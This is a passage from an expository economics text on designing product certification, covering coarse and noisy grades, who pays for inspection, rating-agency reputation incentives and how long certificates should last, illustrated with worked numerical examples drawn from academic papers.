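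The certifier earns 0.25 per heater, as before. The factory's incentive is also the same, because a good heater sells for 0.75 on average and a bad one for 0.25, a difference of 0.5. But the certifier now gains only 0.75 by cheating, because the maker of a bad heater would still pay 1 for a false gold certificate but would have paid 0.25 for an honest silver one. The certifier stays honest if δ is at least 0.75. Buyers can therefore trust a certifier with δ = 0.78 if it uses the lottery, but not if it reveals everything.

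The lottery also tempts the certifier to sell guaranteed gold certificates to makers of good heaters. A maker who expects to earn 0.5 after the honest fee would pay up to 0.5 for the guarantee. If only makers of good heaters accepted, buyers would never notice, since those heaters deserve gold. But makers of bad heaters would accept the same offer, so buyers would catch the certifier half the time. In this example, any δ above 0.67 is enough to deter the certifier from making this offer.

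The noise has reduced neither profit nor investment here, and Pollrich and Wagner prove that there is always some range of discount factors in which noise makes honesty possible without reducing profit. Below that range, the certifier may have to give up some profit to stay credible. If the factory's cost is e⁴/4 instead of e²/2, full disclosure works down to δ = 0.68, and noise extends this to 0.61 with no loss of profit. To remain credible down to 0.57, the certifier must give good heaters gold more often, so that their makers will pay less for certainty. Its profit falls from 0.47 to 0.43, but the share of good heaters rises from 63% to 75%. In this model the extra credibility increases investment at the certifier's expense, although Pollrich and Wagner warn that the welfare gain depends on how buyers react to suspicious certificates.

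A scheme can add noise by withholding its top certificate from some good products, but it should not award that certificate to bad ones. If the rules sometimes gave gold to bad heaters, a buyer who received a bad heater with a gold certificate could not tell bad luck from bribery. Buyers would then have to punish honest certifiers too, and Pollrich and Wagner show that a certification rule of this kind is never credible at a discount factor where full disclosure fails.

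Broad grades can have the same effect as a lottery, which few certifiers would want to run. In another of their examples, products are worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the certifier either gives the better two separate grades or gives both the same pass. Its profit is the same either way, but the most valuable false certificate is worth 1 with separate grades and 0.75 with a single pass. By the formula used above, the single pass lowers the minimum workable δ from 0.88 to 0.84. (The working paper gives 0.84 and 0.80, which do not follow from its formula.) Effort in this example raises the chances of both better outcomes equally. In other cases, a single pass could remove the incentive to do more than the minimum.

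The published version, *Imprecise information disclosure and truthful certification* (2016), warns that regulation may cause a market to fail if its certifiers earn little from their reputations. Such certifiers may have no credible alternative to a vague certificate.

### Coarse certificates that more sellers buy

A less precise certificate can also leave buyers better informed because more sellers use it. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) study sellers who do not know their product's quality, must pay to learn it, and can hide a bad result. Buyers cannot tell an untested product from one with a hidden result.

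Suppose people are selling used heaters. A third are worth $10 to a buyer, a third $50 and a third $60, and each is worth $10 less to its owner. A test costs the certifier $1. If the test reveals exact value, the certifier earns the most by charging $16.67, and 60% of owners take the test at that price. Those whose heaters turn out to be worth $10 hide the result and sell for $30 alongside the untested ones. Owners are paying partly for the chance to do this. If every owner took the test, buyers would offer only $10 for a heater without a result, and owners would pay no more than $10 for the test.

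A regulator could instead require a test that shows only whether a heater is in the top third. The certifier would then charge $10, and every owner would buy the test. Buyers would recognize all the $60 heaters instead of 60% of them, but they could no longer identify any of the $50 ones. The cruder test would explain 43% of the variation in value across all heaters on sale, compared with 34% for the exact test. The certifier prefers the exact test, which earns it $9.40 per owner instead of $9.

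Asseyer and Weksler point to some patterns that fit this explanation. Energy Star, an American label for efficient appliances, has only a few grades and covers 96% of dishwashers sold in the United States. Credit ratings have about 20 steps, and only about half of American municipal bonds carry one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, note that the mandatory label for large appliances, which does not have to attract volunteers, gives exact energy use. But these comparisons cannot separate the two explanations for coarse grades, because Pollrich and Wagner also expect coarse grades in small markets, such as eco-labels, and finer grades in large ones, such as credit ratings.

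In Asseyer and Weksler's model, every heater finds a buyer with or without a test, so testing uses resources without benefiting society. The case for the cruder test therefore depends on information having some further use, such as encouraging sellers to invest in quality.

### Who should buy the certificate

Stahl and Strausz find that what buyers learn depends on whether the buyer or the seller pays for the inspection, even if the certifier is always honest. A missing certificate is a bad sign when sellers pay, but when buyers pay it shows only that no inspection took place.

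Suppose 3 of 12 heaters are good. A good one costs 55 to make and is worth 100, while a poor one costs nothing to make and is worth 20. Inspections cost the certifier nothing. If sellers pay, the certifier charges 45, which is the whole profit on a good heater. Makers of good heaters buy certificates, and buyers correctly infer that the other nine heaters are worth 20. All 12 heaters sell, and the certifier earns 135.

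If buyers pay, the certifier's best price is 20. Makers of the three good heaters ask for 60, and on average three of the nine makers of poor ones ask for 60 too. A buyer who sees that price has an even chance of getting a good heater and orders an inspection two times in three. On average, buyers reject two poor heaters, which then go unsold, and overpay for one. The certifier earns only 80 from four inspections. It also has a perverse incentive to keep buyers uncertain, because they value an inspection most when they are most uncertain. Its best price keeps them at even odds.

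The certifier therefore prefers to sell to sellers rather than buyers, and a regulator who wants transparency prefers this too. In a study of the car industry that Stahl and Strausz cite, suppliers requested about 80% of the tests on car modules. The exception is a certifier that can charge less than its costs, because buyers can then keep sellers honest by having only some products inspected. This could justify subsidized consumer organizations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sells its test results to the public. It used to get products from their makers, but now buys them from shops because it found that makers had manipulated the samples.

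This comparison leaves out bribery. Stahl and Strausz accept that it would be better for buyers to pay if capture were much worse when sellers paid, but they note that a bad seller wants a false certificate no matter who ordered the inspection.

### How demanding the standard should be

Whether a certifier that cares about safety leads to safer heaters than one that works for the industry depends partly on when firms invest. Bizzotto and Harstad (2023), in *The Certifier for the Long Run*, study firms that invest before the certifier sets its threshold, and compare a non-governmental organization (NGO) with an industry body, which choose different thresholds.

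In an invented example, buyers pay s for a heater certified at safety level s and nothing for an uncertified one. Reaching that level costs the factory s²/2, or s²/5 if it has already spent 0.5 on better equipment. The industry body chooses the threshold that maximizes the factory's profit, while the NGO chooses the highest threshold the factory is willing to meet.

Without the equipment, the industry body would set a threshold of 1 and the NGO would set 2. With it, they would set 2.5 and 5. Under the industry body, the equipment raises the factory's profit from 0.5 to 1.25, so the factory buys it and the threshold is 2.5. Under the NGO, the factory expects the threshold to take all its profit whether it invests or not. It therefore doesn't invest, and the threshold is 2, so the factory is less safe than under the industry body even though the NGO cares more about safety.

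If the NGO could commit in advance to a threshold of 4.4, the factory would earn 0.53 before paying for the equipment, which would make the investment just worthwhile. A demanding certifier therefore benefits from announcing its threshold early and giving up the power to raise it after firms improve. If the factory has no useful investment to make, this problem disappears and the NGO's heaters are safer.

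### Evidence from restaurant grade cards

The best-known test of whether disclosure improves quality comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but customers seldom saw the results. Some cities in the county made display compulsory sooner than others, so *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could compare restaurants with and without the requirement.

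Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Jin and Leslie estimated that revenue increased by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C, which gave restaurants a financial reason to clean up. But more generous inspectors could also have raised the scores, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and estimated that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

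That last result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined it with more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. They also found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, so the fall in admissions was probably due to the outbreak ending.

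The revenue estimates do not depend on the hospital data, so they are still good evidence that a simple, visible grade can give sellers a reason to improve. The rise in scores is weaker evidence that restaurants did improve, because the scores rely on the inspectors' own judgment. The Los Angeles case also does not test the models of profit-seeking certifiers, because the county chose the grades and restaurants could not refuse inspection.

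## Finding out whether a certifier gains from being thought strict or lenient

A private certifier, unlike Los Angeles County, has to attract the sellers it inspects. Buyers want it to catch bad products, but sellers decide whether to apply. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice-president of the credit rating agency Moody's, said that the agency's main motive was to preserve its track record. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president, described a deliberate strategy to make Moody's culture "business-friendly". Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, quote both men and study how a certifier balances the two aims.

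The honesty condition assumes that a certifier loses business when its reputation for accuracy falls. In their model it may gain business instead.

### How a certifier can seem too accurate

In the model, each seller knows whether its product is good. The certifier passes every good product and catches a bad one with a probability that depends on its technology and hidden effort. Sellers pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result.

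Suppose there are 1,000 heater makers, 400 with a good heater and 600 with a bad one. Buyers value a good heater at 1 and a bad one at 0. Each maker of a good heater could instead put it to another use, such as selling it abroad, and the value of that use is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across these makers. Bad heaters have no other use. Without a certifier, nobody trades. At a price of 0.5, for example, makers would offer 200 good heaters and 600 bad ones, worth only 0.25 on average. At any other positive price, the heaters offered would also be worth less on average than the price.

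Now a certifier charges 0.25. The maker of a good heater applies if the price of a certified heater, minus the fee, is more than the heater is worth elsewhere. The maker of a bad heater is gambling on getting through. Such makers keep applying until the price has fallen so far that the gamble only breaks even. If the certifier catches half of bad heaters, that happens at a price of 0.5, because an even chance of 0.5 is worth the fee of 0.25. The results for different levels of accuracy are:

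| Bad heaters caught | Price of a certified heater | Good heaters entered | Bad heaters entered | Fee income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 200 | 75 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 150 | 225 | 94 |
| 67% | 0.75 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 74% | 0.96 | 285 | 44 | 82 |

Greater accuracy always attracts more makers of good heaters, because it raises the price. Makers of bad heaters like the higher price too, but greater accuracy also makes them more likely to fail the test. Once the certifier catches more than two-thirds of bad heaters, it loses makers of bad heaters faster than it gains makers of good ones, and its income falls. Buyers and sellers together would still be better off with the stricter test. Trade creates a value of 183 when the certifier catches 74% of bad heaters, compared with 150 when it catches 67%.

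Profit does not always peak at an intermediate reputation. If the best available test caught only 60% of bad heaters, a better reputation would always raise profit. The most profitable detection rate also depends on the fee, rising to 71% when the fee is 0.20. The abstract of the published version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2018), accordingly says only that profit "can be" highest at an intermediate reputation.

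### Why a strict name can lead to a weaker test

Suppose the certifier's technology catches either 50% or 74% of bad heaters, and nobody, including the certifier, knows which. The certifier's reputation is the probability that it has the better technology. After each sale, everyone learns whether the heater was good and updates that probability. The certifier can secretly make its test slightly more or less accurate, but either change costs it something. To weaken the test, for example, it may have to falsify the data that go into it and risk a lawsuit.

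Suppose a certifier has a reputation of 90% and its next applicant has a bad heater. If the certifier catches the heater, its reputation rises to 93% and its expected fee income in the next period is 90.6 per 1,000 makers. If it lets the heater through, its reputation falls to 82% but its expected income is 97.6, so it gains by making its test a little worse.

A certifier with a reputation of 30% has the opposite incentive. It can expect 92.7 after catching a bad heater and 83.7 after missing one, so it tries harder to be accurate. In this example the incentive reverses at a reputation of about 72%.

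In this model, the certifier weakens its test to attract future applicants, even though nobody has bribed it and its fee does not depend on the result. In 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with the attorney general of New York to charge their fees in advance. Such a rule removes the immediate reward for a favorable rating, but not the incentive to attract future applicants. Buyers expect the weaker test and allow for it, much as employers allow for a manager's extra effort in Holmström's model. The harm is that a certificate is worth less, so some good heaters go unsold.

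The model's main limitation is that the fee cannot change with the certifier's reputation. A certifier that could raise its fee as its reputation improved might prefer to stay accurate. Bouvard and Levy consider this assumption reasonable in the short run and in heavily regulated markets, and leave the combined effect of pricing and reputation for later work.

### Whether a second certifier helps

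The effect of a rival certifier depends on whether each seller uses one certifier or several. Suppose first that each can use only one. Makers of good heaters go to the certifier with the better reputation, because heaters with its certificate sell for more. Makers of bad heaters have to follow, since a certificate is worthless if no good heater carries it. The more reputable certifier therefore gets the whole market.

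The threat of a rival gives a strict certifier a reason to stay strict. Suppose the certifier with a reputation of 90% expects a rival to enter, and the rival's reputation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Catching a bad heater now brings the certifier an expected income of 84.3, while missing one brings 80.4, because a lower reputation makes it more likely to lose everything to the rival. The reputation that earns it the most rises from 69% to 93%.

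Bouvard and Levy prove that this kind of competition always reduces the incentive to weaken a test. They do not find that it always improves accuracy, because a certifier with a poor reputation that expects to lose its market has less future income to work for. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, also reaches a less favorable result for rating agencies that can gain immediately by lying, because competition in that setting reduces the value of a good reputation but not the gain from a lie.

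If sellers can hold several certificates and an extra one is cheap enough, every seller who applies to one certifier applies to both. The certifiers then have the same clients and earn the same profit, whatever their separate reputations. Applicants care about how strict the two tests are in combination.

Suppose two certifiers charge 0.125 each, so both certificates together cost what one did before. Their income is again greatest when they catch two-thirds of bad heaters between them. If one is known to catch 40%, the other would want to be known for catching 44%. If the first improves to 50%, the second would prefer 33%. Each certifier wants to be more lenient when the other is stricter, so in this model a certifier that was already weakening its test weakens it further when a competitor enters.

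Two mediocre tests can still tell buyers more than one good test, and Bouvard and Levy acknowledge that the overall effect would be unclear if both certifiers were active from the start. They also leave out sellers who collect several results in secret and show only the best. But holding several certificates is common in some markets. In a sample of 8,767 corporate bonds that they cite, 99.5% had ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's, and 70% had a Fitch rating.

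Designers of a scheme that requires two certificates should therefore not assume that each certifier will be as careful as it would be alone. Measuring and publishing each certifier's detection rate separately helps, although sellers will also learn from the rates which certifier is easier to satisfy.

### A second reputation that buyers cannot see

In Bouvard and Levy's model everyone sees the same record, so a certifier cannot become known for leniency without losing credibility. If sellers return and learn things that buyers do not, a certifier may be able to become known to sellers as lenient and still keep its credibility with buyers.

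A certifier can have one reputation with the firms it certifies and another with buyers. Suppose the inspector from the first section, whom everyone initially thinks honest with probability 0.8, passes a bad heater that happens not to break down. The factory knows the heater is bad, so its estimate that the inspector is honest falls to 0.29, as before. Buyers see only a certified heater that works, so their estimate falls only to 0.73. The factory now has more reason to take its next bad heater to this inspector.

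*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) describes a double reputation among credit rating agencies. They want investors to find them credible, but they also want issuers, the firms whose securities they rate, to know privately that they are lenient. In markets with few issuers, an agency may inflate ratings to build the second reputation. Part of the benefit to the agency depends on the issuer returning with another security and remembering the inflated rating when it chooses an agency.

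Frenkel uses the model to explain why ratings were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis for securities backed by mortgages and other debts, a market with few issuers. The explanation fits the pattern, but these securities were also unusual in other ways, such as their complexity and the short record from which to judge mistakes.

In Frenkel's model, the certifier inflates ratings to show issuers that it will treat them leniently, so no issuer has to threaten to leave, as a large client might, or promise anything in return.

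### When an honest expert gives bad advice

A certifier may also be too strict because it fears seeming lenient. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to show that an expert's wish to look good can destroy all the value of a market. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the reasoning step by step.

Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up. The motorist's payoff is 1 from the right repair and −2 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic gets the same payoffs as the motorist, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes only once and knows which repairs the mechanic made before, but not what those cars needed.

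Motorists initially think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. They are willing to come if they put that chance below 67% and expect an honest mechanic to make the right repair. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest, because a dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so only half the time. After four replacements in a row, the chance is 64%. A fifth would raise it to 78%, and motorists would stop coming.

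Suppose the fifth car needs a new engine. If the honest mechanic replaces it, they earn 1 and never see another customer. If they do a useless tune-up, they lose 2 but prove they are not the dishonest type, which never does tune-ups. At a discount factor of 0.9, their future business could then be worth 9. The mechanic therefore does a tune-up whatever the car needs. The fifth motorist foresees this and stays at home.

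Four engine replacements in a row are therefore already enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after three. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first motorist, who also stays at home even though nine in ten mechanics are honest and perfectly competent.

An inspector whom buyers suspect of passing everything is in a similar position. After a long run of good heaters, the inspector could look independent by refusing another good one. This extends the argument to inspectors, whom neither paper studies.

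The market collapses completely only under strong assumptions. Ely and colleagues find that this does not happen if motorists think it likely enough that the mechanic is honest on principle and would never do a useless tune-up, if they can see exactly how the mechanic's repairs depend on what cars need, or if the mechanic can make customers a large enough visible gift. Imperfect information about whether past repairs worked does not prevent the collapse. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, care about the long run. Regular customers, who cause the trouble in Frenkel's model, can therefore be a remedy when an expert is afraid of looking biased.

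Hiding old records is not an easy solution. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines the mechanic's problem when motorists see only recent repairs. The harm remains if they see many periods, and disappears if they see few only because they then never learn enough to change their decisions.

### Hiding behind the verdict that people expect

A certifier may know that it is not very good at its job and fear that others will find out, whereas the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car and fears looking dishonest. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) studies a rating agency that knows its own ability and cares only about looking able. An able agency always identifies good and bad projects correctly and reports what it finds. A weak agency's signal is right half the time.

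Suppose investors are 80% sure the agency is able, and public information gives the project a 90% chance of being good. If weak agencies always issue a good rating in this case, a good rating that proves correct leaves the agency's reputation at 0.8, so its expected reputation from giving one is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A bad rating would prove ability if the project failed, but the chance of failure is only 10%. The weak agency therefore gives the expected good rating, whatever its own signal.

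In Mariano's basic model, a weak agency does no harm by ignoring its signal, because the signal is no better than a coin toss. Mariano argues that the results carry over to more general kinds of information, in which case an agency would be ignoring useful information.

The weak agency can also be too cautious. A bad rating makes it harder for a project to raise money, so a good project may fail because of the rating and appear to confirm it. Suppose public information now gives the project a 55% chance of being good, and 80% of good projects fail after a bad rating. A weak agency will be seen to be wrong 45% of the time if it issues a good rating, but only 11% of the time if it issues a bad one. Its expected reputation is 0.55 with a good rating and 0.60 with a bad one, even when investors expect weak agencies always to choose the bad one, so it issues a bad rating although the project is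 more likely to be good than bad.

Competition changes the direction of a rating agency's errors. An agency that rivals might replace has to show that it knows something the public doesn't, so a weak agency contradicts public information more often. If a bad rating would lead the issuer to ask a newcomer for a second opinion, the weak agency also has a reason to give good ratings, to keep the newcomer from getting that chance.

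### Finding out which case applies

The models predict distortions in different directions because their assumptions differ about what the certifier knows and who learns from its decisions.

| Model | What the certifier knows about itself | Who sees the record | Do clients return? | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouvard and Levy | No more than the public | Everyone sees results and true quality | No | A certifier with a strict name weakens its test |
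| Frenkel | Its own motives | Issuers learn more than investors | Yes | Inflated ratings |
| Ely and Välimäki | That it is honest | Customers see the advice but not whether it was right | No | Wrong advice that looks unbiased |
| Mariano | How able it is | Everyone sees ratings and outcomes, but a bad rating can cause a failure | No | Ratings that conform, or are too cautious or too bold |

Someone deciding whether to trust a certifier can first check whether applications rise or fall after it publicly makes a mistake. If they fall, sellers value accuracy and reputation is working as it should. If they rise, the certifier may be benefiting from a reputation for being more lenient. In the heater example, the certifier with a reputation of 90% would get only 5% more applications after a mistake, which would be hard to notice. But about a third more bad heaters would be entered, and the certifier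 would refuse 29% of applications instead of 23%. A higher refusal rate therefore does not always mean that a certifier has become stricter.

The client list shows whether a certifier could have a double reputation, as strict among buyers and lenient among sellers. The danger is greatest when a few sellers return often and buyers seldom learn the true quality. A user can then compare products that received the same certificate. If products from regular clients fail more often than those from one-time clients, the certifier may be favoring the regulars. The comparison has to allow for product type, because regular clients may make riskier products.

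Retesting certified products reveals leniency, but to find excessive strictness, an independent laboratory also has to retest refused products and see which were good. If the certifier is trying to look unbiased, it will tend to refuse good products after a long run of passes. If it is hiding a lack of ability, its mistaken refusals will be most common where a refusal keeps the product off the market and so prevents anyone from proving the certifier wrong.

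Conformity is harder to detect, because a certifier may agree with public opinion simply because public opinion is right. It helps to record what buyers expected before each verdict and then look at the cases in which the certifier disagreed. A certifier that never disagrees gives buyers little reason to pay for its opinion. If it often disagrees and is usually wrong, it may be trying to impress them.

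All these checks require someone to eventually learn the true quality. In Elamin's *Believe Only What You See*, a rating agency whose ratings nobody can verify does not reveal what it knows in any equilibrium, however patient it is. If there is any chance of verification, a patient enough agency can be fully informative.

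## Setting how long a certificate lasts and when to inspect again

An inspection shows a factory's quality only on the day it takes place, so someone has to decide how long each certificate lasts. Frequent renewal keeps buyers better informed, but it costs more in fees and, under some conditions, removes the factory's reason to take care.

### Quality that needs upkeep

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn treat quality as a stock built up by past investment. Quality is either high or low, and it can change only when a shock arrives, such as the departure of a skilled foreman. Shocks arrive at random, on average λ times a year. If the factory is investing fully when a shock arrives, quality is high until the next one, and if it is investing nothing, quality is low.

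Buyers see neither the investment nor the shocks. The factory's reputation p is the probability they assign to high quality, and ã is the investment they expect, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Without news, reputation changes at the rate

dp/dt = λ(ã − p).

Reputation rises while p is below ã and falls while p is above it. Suppose shocks come once every ten years on average, so λ = 0.1. If buyers know that a factory is good today but believe it has stopped investing, its reputation falls from 1 to 0.90 in a year and to 0.37 in ten years.

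*Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) adds an honest certifier to this model and removes all other news. At any moment the factory can pay a fee to prove its current quality to everyone. The factory knows its own quality, so it pays only when quality is high. The fee represents the whole cost of certification, including the work of preparing for it.

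In the example, the factory earns p a year, so a fully trusted factory earns 1. It discounts future profit at r = 0.1 a year, and full investment costs it k = 0.2 a year. A good factory that always invested and buyers always trusted would make a profit of 0.8 a year, with a present value of 8. Without a certifier, a factory known to be good today would have no reason to invest, because nobody would see the result. Its reputation would drift down from 1, and its future profit would have a present value of 5.

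### How frequent renewal can eat up the gains

Suppose buyers expect a good factory to renew its certificate whenever its reputation falls to a certain level. If it does not renew at that point, they conclude its quality has become low, and its reputation drops to zero. This is a Markov perfect (reputation-based) equilibrium.

A factory in such an equilibrium never invests while its reputation is above the renewal level, so its quality decays until renewal is due. Suppose renewal is due when reputation falls to 0.89, but buyers expect full investment once it has fallen to 0.95. Reputation would then stop falling at 0.95, and the factory would never have to renew. It would therefore gain nothing by investing, and buyers would be wrong to expect it to.

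With the numbers above, the equilibria in which the factory invests fully after failing to renew look like this:

| Fee | Reputation at renewal | Time between renewals | Expected later fees, present value | Value of a newly certified factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.1 years | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 years | 3.7 | 2.3 |

At either fee, the factory would be better off if nobody could certify it, since it would then be worth 5. It would also be better off with the higher fee than the lower one, because halving the fee more than doubles the number of renewals, so the factory spends more on certification in total.

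This happens because the factory's gain from having high quality is limited. Investment raises the chance of high quality at rate λ and costs k, so it is worthwhile when high quality is worth more than k/λ, which is 2 here. At renewal, high quality is worth the value of a new certificate minus the fee. If that exceeded 2, the factory would want to invest just before renewal. Buyers would foresee this, its reputation would stop falling, and renewal would never come due. A new certificate can therefore be worth at most 2 plus the fee. When the fee drops, renewals have to become frequent enough to lower the certificate's value too.

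The factory invests only after it has failed to renew and its reputation is zero. It then only breaks even on the investment, so a factory that starts with low quality gains nothing from the certifier's existence.

Other equilibria are worse. At a fee of 0.6, buyers could expect renewal about every eight months. The factory would then never invest, and a new certificate would be worth exactly its fee. Marinovic and colleagues call this an over-certification trap. A factory cannot escape it by waiting longer to renew, because buyers cannot tell whether it is saving money or has lost its quality.

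A certifier with negligible costs has little reason to help. Counting the first certificate, halving the fee raises the present value of the factory's total payments from 3.93 to 3.97, so the certifier gains a little while the factory becomes poorer.

Marinovic and colleagues see a possible example of such a trap in ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards under which independent bodies have certified more than a million organizations. They quote the critic Scott Dalgleish, who wrote that managers found the paperwork excessive but kept their registration because almost all their big customers required it. A trap would produce this complaint, but so would a standard that was useful to customers and tiresome for suppliers.

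### Counting the years since the last certificate

The trap disappears if buyers judge when renewal is due by the time elapsed instead of by the factory's reputation. Suppose an industry body announces that a certified factory must renew after a fixed number of years. Buyers can then expect the factory to invest throughout. Its reputation stays at 1, but it must still renew on schedule.

In the best equilibrium, a certified factory that misses its renewal date loses its place in the scheme for good, and buyers then treat it as they would in the worst version of the trap. They treat a factory that renews early the same way, which keeps renewals from becoming more frequent. With a fee of 0.6, the factory renews every 6.0 years and is worth 7.3 just after certification. With a fee of 0.3, it renews every 6.5 years and is worth 7.7. Cheaper certification now helps the factory, and its value approaches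 the ideal of 8 as the fee approaches zero.

The interval cannot be longer because a factory has the least incentive to invest just after renewal, when the reward is years away and another shock may undo the investment before the next inspection. A high-quality factory also has no reason to skip renewal, since expulsion would cost it far more than the fee.

A new factory needs different treatment. It starts with low quality, and even if it invests fully it has to wait for a shock before its quality improves. It may therefore fail its first inspection through bad luck. A lenient scheme lets it try again as often as it likes, while a harsh one excludes it after a single failure. With a fee of 0.6, the two compare as follows:

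| | Wait before inspection | Chance of passing | Value of a new factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.7 years | 31% | 2.5 |
| Harsh | 6.0 years | 45% | 1.8 |

The threat of exclusion motivates the factory more strongly, so inspections can happen later under the harsh scheme, which saves on fees. But that scheme would exclude 55% of the factories that had done everything right. The lenient scheme is better here, as it always is when the fee is low enough.

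The harsh scheme can be better than the lenient one when certification is expensive and quality improves quickly and cheaply. Suppose shocks come every two years on average, investment costs 0.1 a year, the discount rate is 5% and the certification fee is 1, equal to a year's revenue. The harsh scheme inspects after 7.8 years, by which time 98% of the factories that invested are good. A new factory is worth 13.9 under the harsh scheme and 13.7 under the lenient one.

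Established factories do not need the same leniency, because in this model a good factory that keeps investing never loses its quality. A missed renewal therefore proves that the factory stopped investing. Marinovic and colleagues add that a scheme meant to keep competitors out would probably be harsher on newcomers, so someone judging an industry's own scheme can check whether it punishes newcomers or established factories more severely.

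Their best scheme also makes a new factory wait for its inspection date even if its quality improves earlier. Letting the factory prove improvement at once would leave its average revenue the same and make it pay the fee sooner. Buyers already allow for the chance that a factory waiting for inspection has improved, but if it could prove this at once, they would assume that a factory without a certificate was still bad.

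### Certificates with a fixed term and an open door

Many schemes are more forgiving than this. They set a fixed term and allow a firm whose certificate has lapsed to return as soon as it can pass. In the online appendix to their paper, Marinovic and colleagues show that such a scheme works best with an intermediate term. For the heater factory, at a fee of 0.6, their formulas give:

| Term | Time without investment after renewal | Factories still good at expiry | Value of a newly certified factory |
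|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 100% | 5.3 |
| 3.4 years | None | 100% | 6.5 |
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 87% | 6.0 |
| 10 years | 7.2 years | 61% | 5.6 |

Two-year certificates keep the factory careful but cost too much in fees. With a ten-year certificate, the factory neglects its quality for seven years and then tries to restore it before the inspector returns. Buyers know this, so its reputation falls and then recovers as renewal approaches. The best term is 3.4 years, shorter than the 6.0 years that the strict scheme allows, because a factory that can regain certification whenever it improves has less to fear from a lapse.

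The strict scheme can be hard to keep to in practice, however, because it may require the certifier to turn away a firm that has improved and is willing to pay. Marinovic and colleagues find that when certification is cheap, the forgiving scheme is almost as good and much easier to keep to.

### How much of this survives in a less tidy world

The contrast between renewing by reputation and renewing by date depends heavily on the assumption that full investment keeps high quality from ever falling. If a careful factory could still lose its quality now and then, its reputation would drift down slowly even while buyers expected it to invest. Renewing at a set reputation level could then work like renewing on a set date. If its reputation took five years to fall from 1 to 0.97, for example, renewing at 0.97 would be the same as renewing every five years. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that,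 with this change and a low enough fee, the factory would invest at all times in some reputation-based equilibria.

The trap itself is more robust, because buyers could still expect needlessly frequent renewal and would still suspect a factory that delayed of hiding something. Announcing a term is useful in either case, because buyers then know when the lack of a new certificate is a bad sign.

The model also leaves out customer reviews, warranties and repeat business, which give a factory other reasons to take care. It fits best where customers buy rarely and cannot easily judge what they got. *A dynamic model of certification and reputation*, by van der Schaar and Zhang (2015), includes public news, but its firms have fixed quality. Each firm in that model certifies at most once, so the paper does not cover renewal.

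Since 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance has offered American health plans voluntary accreditation that expires after three years. Preparing for it and paying the fees costs a plan between $30,000 and $100,000. Patients cannot easily judge a plan's quality, which depends on staff and procedures that last for years but need upkeep. A term of a few years suits these conditions, but no one can tell whether three is right without knowing how fast a neglected plan gets worse.

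Shortening a certificate's term can provoke opposition from the people who hold it, as it did among American doctors. Almost three-quarters of doctors in the United States hold certificates from specialty boards. From 1990 the boards required renewal every ten years. In 2014 they shortened this to every two to five years and added further requirements, which took a doctor 5 to 20 hours a year and cost $1,940 over ten years. More than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to bring back the ten-year system. The time was probably worth more to them than the fee, since 50 to 200 hours over a decade would equal $1,940 only if a doctor's time were worth $10 to $39 an hour.

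The petition shows that renewal was a burden but not that it had become too frequent. Medical knowledge goes out of date even for conscientious doctors, so the assumption behind the most extreme version of the trap does not hold for them. Choosing between the two certificate terms would require evidence on how quickly doctors' skills decline after an examination.

### When the overseer chooses the date

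A regulator that pays for inspections can also decide whether to announce them. Frequent inspections then don't reduce the firm's profit, but each one costs the regulator money. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, look for the cheapest plan that keeps a firm investing fully at all times. The regulator publishes every result, and fines are too small to matter, so the firm cares only about its reputation. Even full investment leaves some risk of low quality.

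With the same r, λ and k as before, being good rather than bad on inspection day is worth 5 to the factory. The factory discounts that value for the time until the next inspection and for the chance that another shock will come first, and it invests only if at least 2, or 40%, is left. To keep the factory investing, a regulator that announces its visits must schedule them at most 4.6 years apart.

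When inspections are announced, the factory has barely enough reason to invest just after one and far more than enough just before the next, so some of the incentive is wasted. A regulator that is equally likely to inspect on any day keeps the incentive constant at exactly the level needed. It then needs to inspect only once every 7.5 years on average, which lowers the present value of its inspection costs by 23%.

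Random visits give the regulator less information than regular ones. At that rate, about 7% of factories would wait more than 20 years for a visit, while others would have two within a year. If the regulator needs the information itself, for instance to ground an unsafe aircraft, regular visits are better. The American aviation regulator requires certain checks after every 400 to 600 hours of flight. Restaurant inspectors usually come unannounced, since staff can clean a kitchen in a morning.

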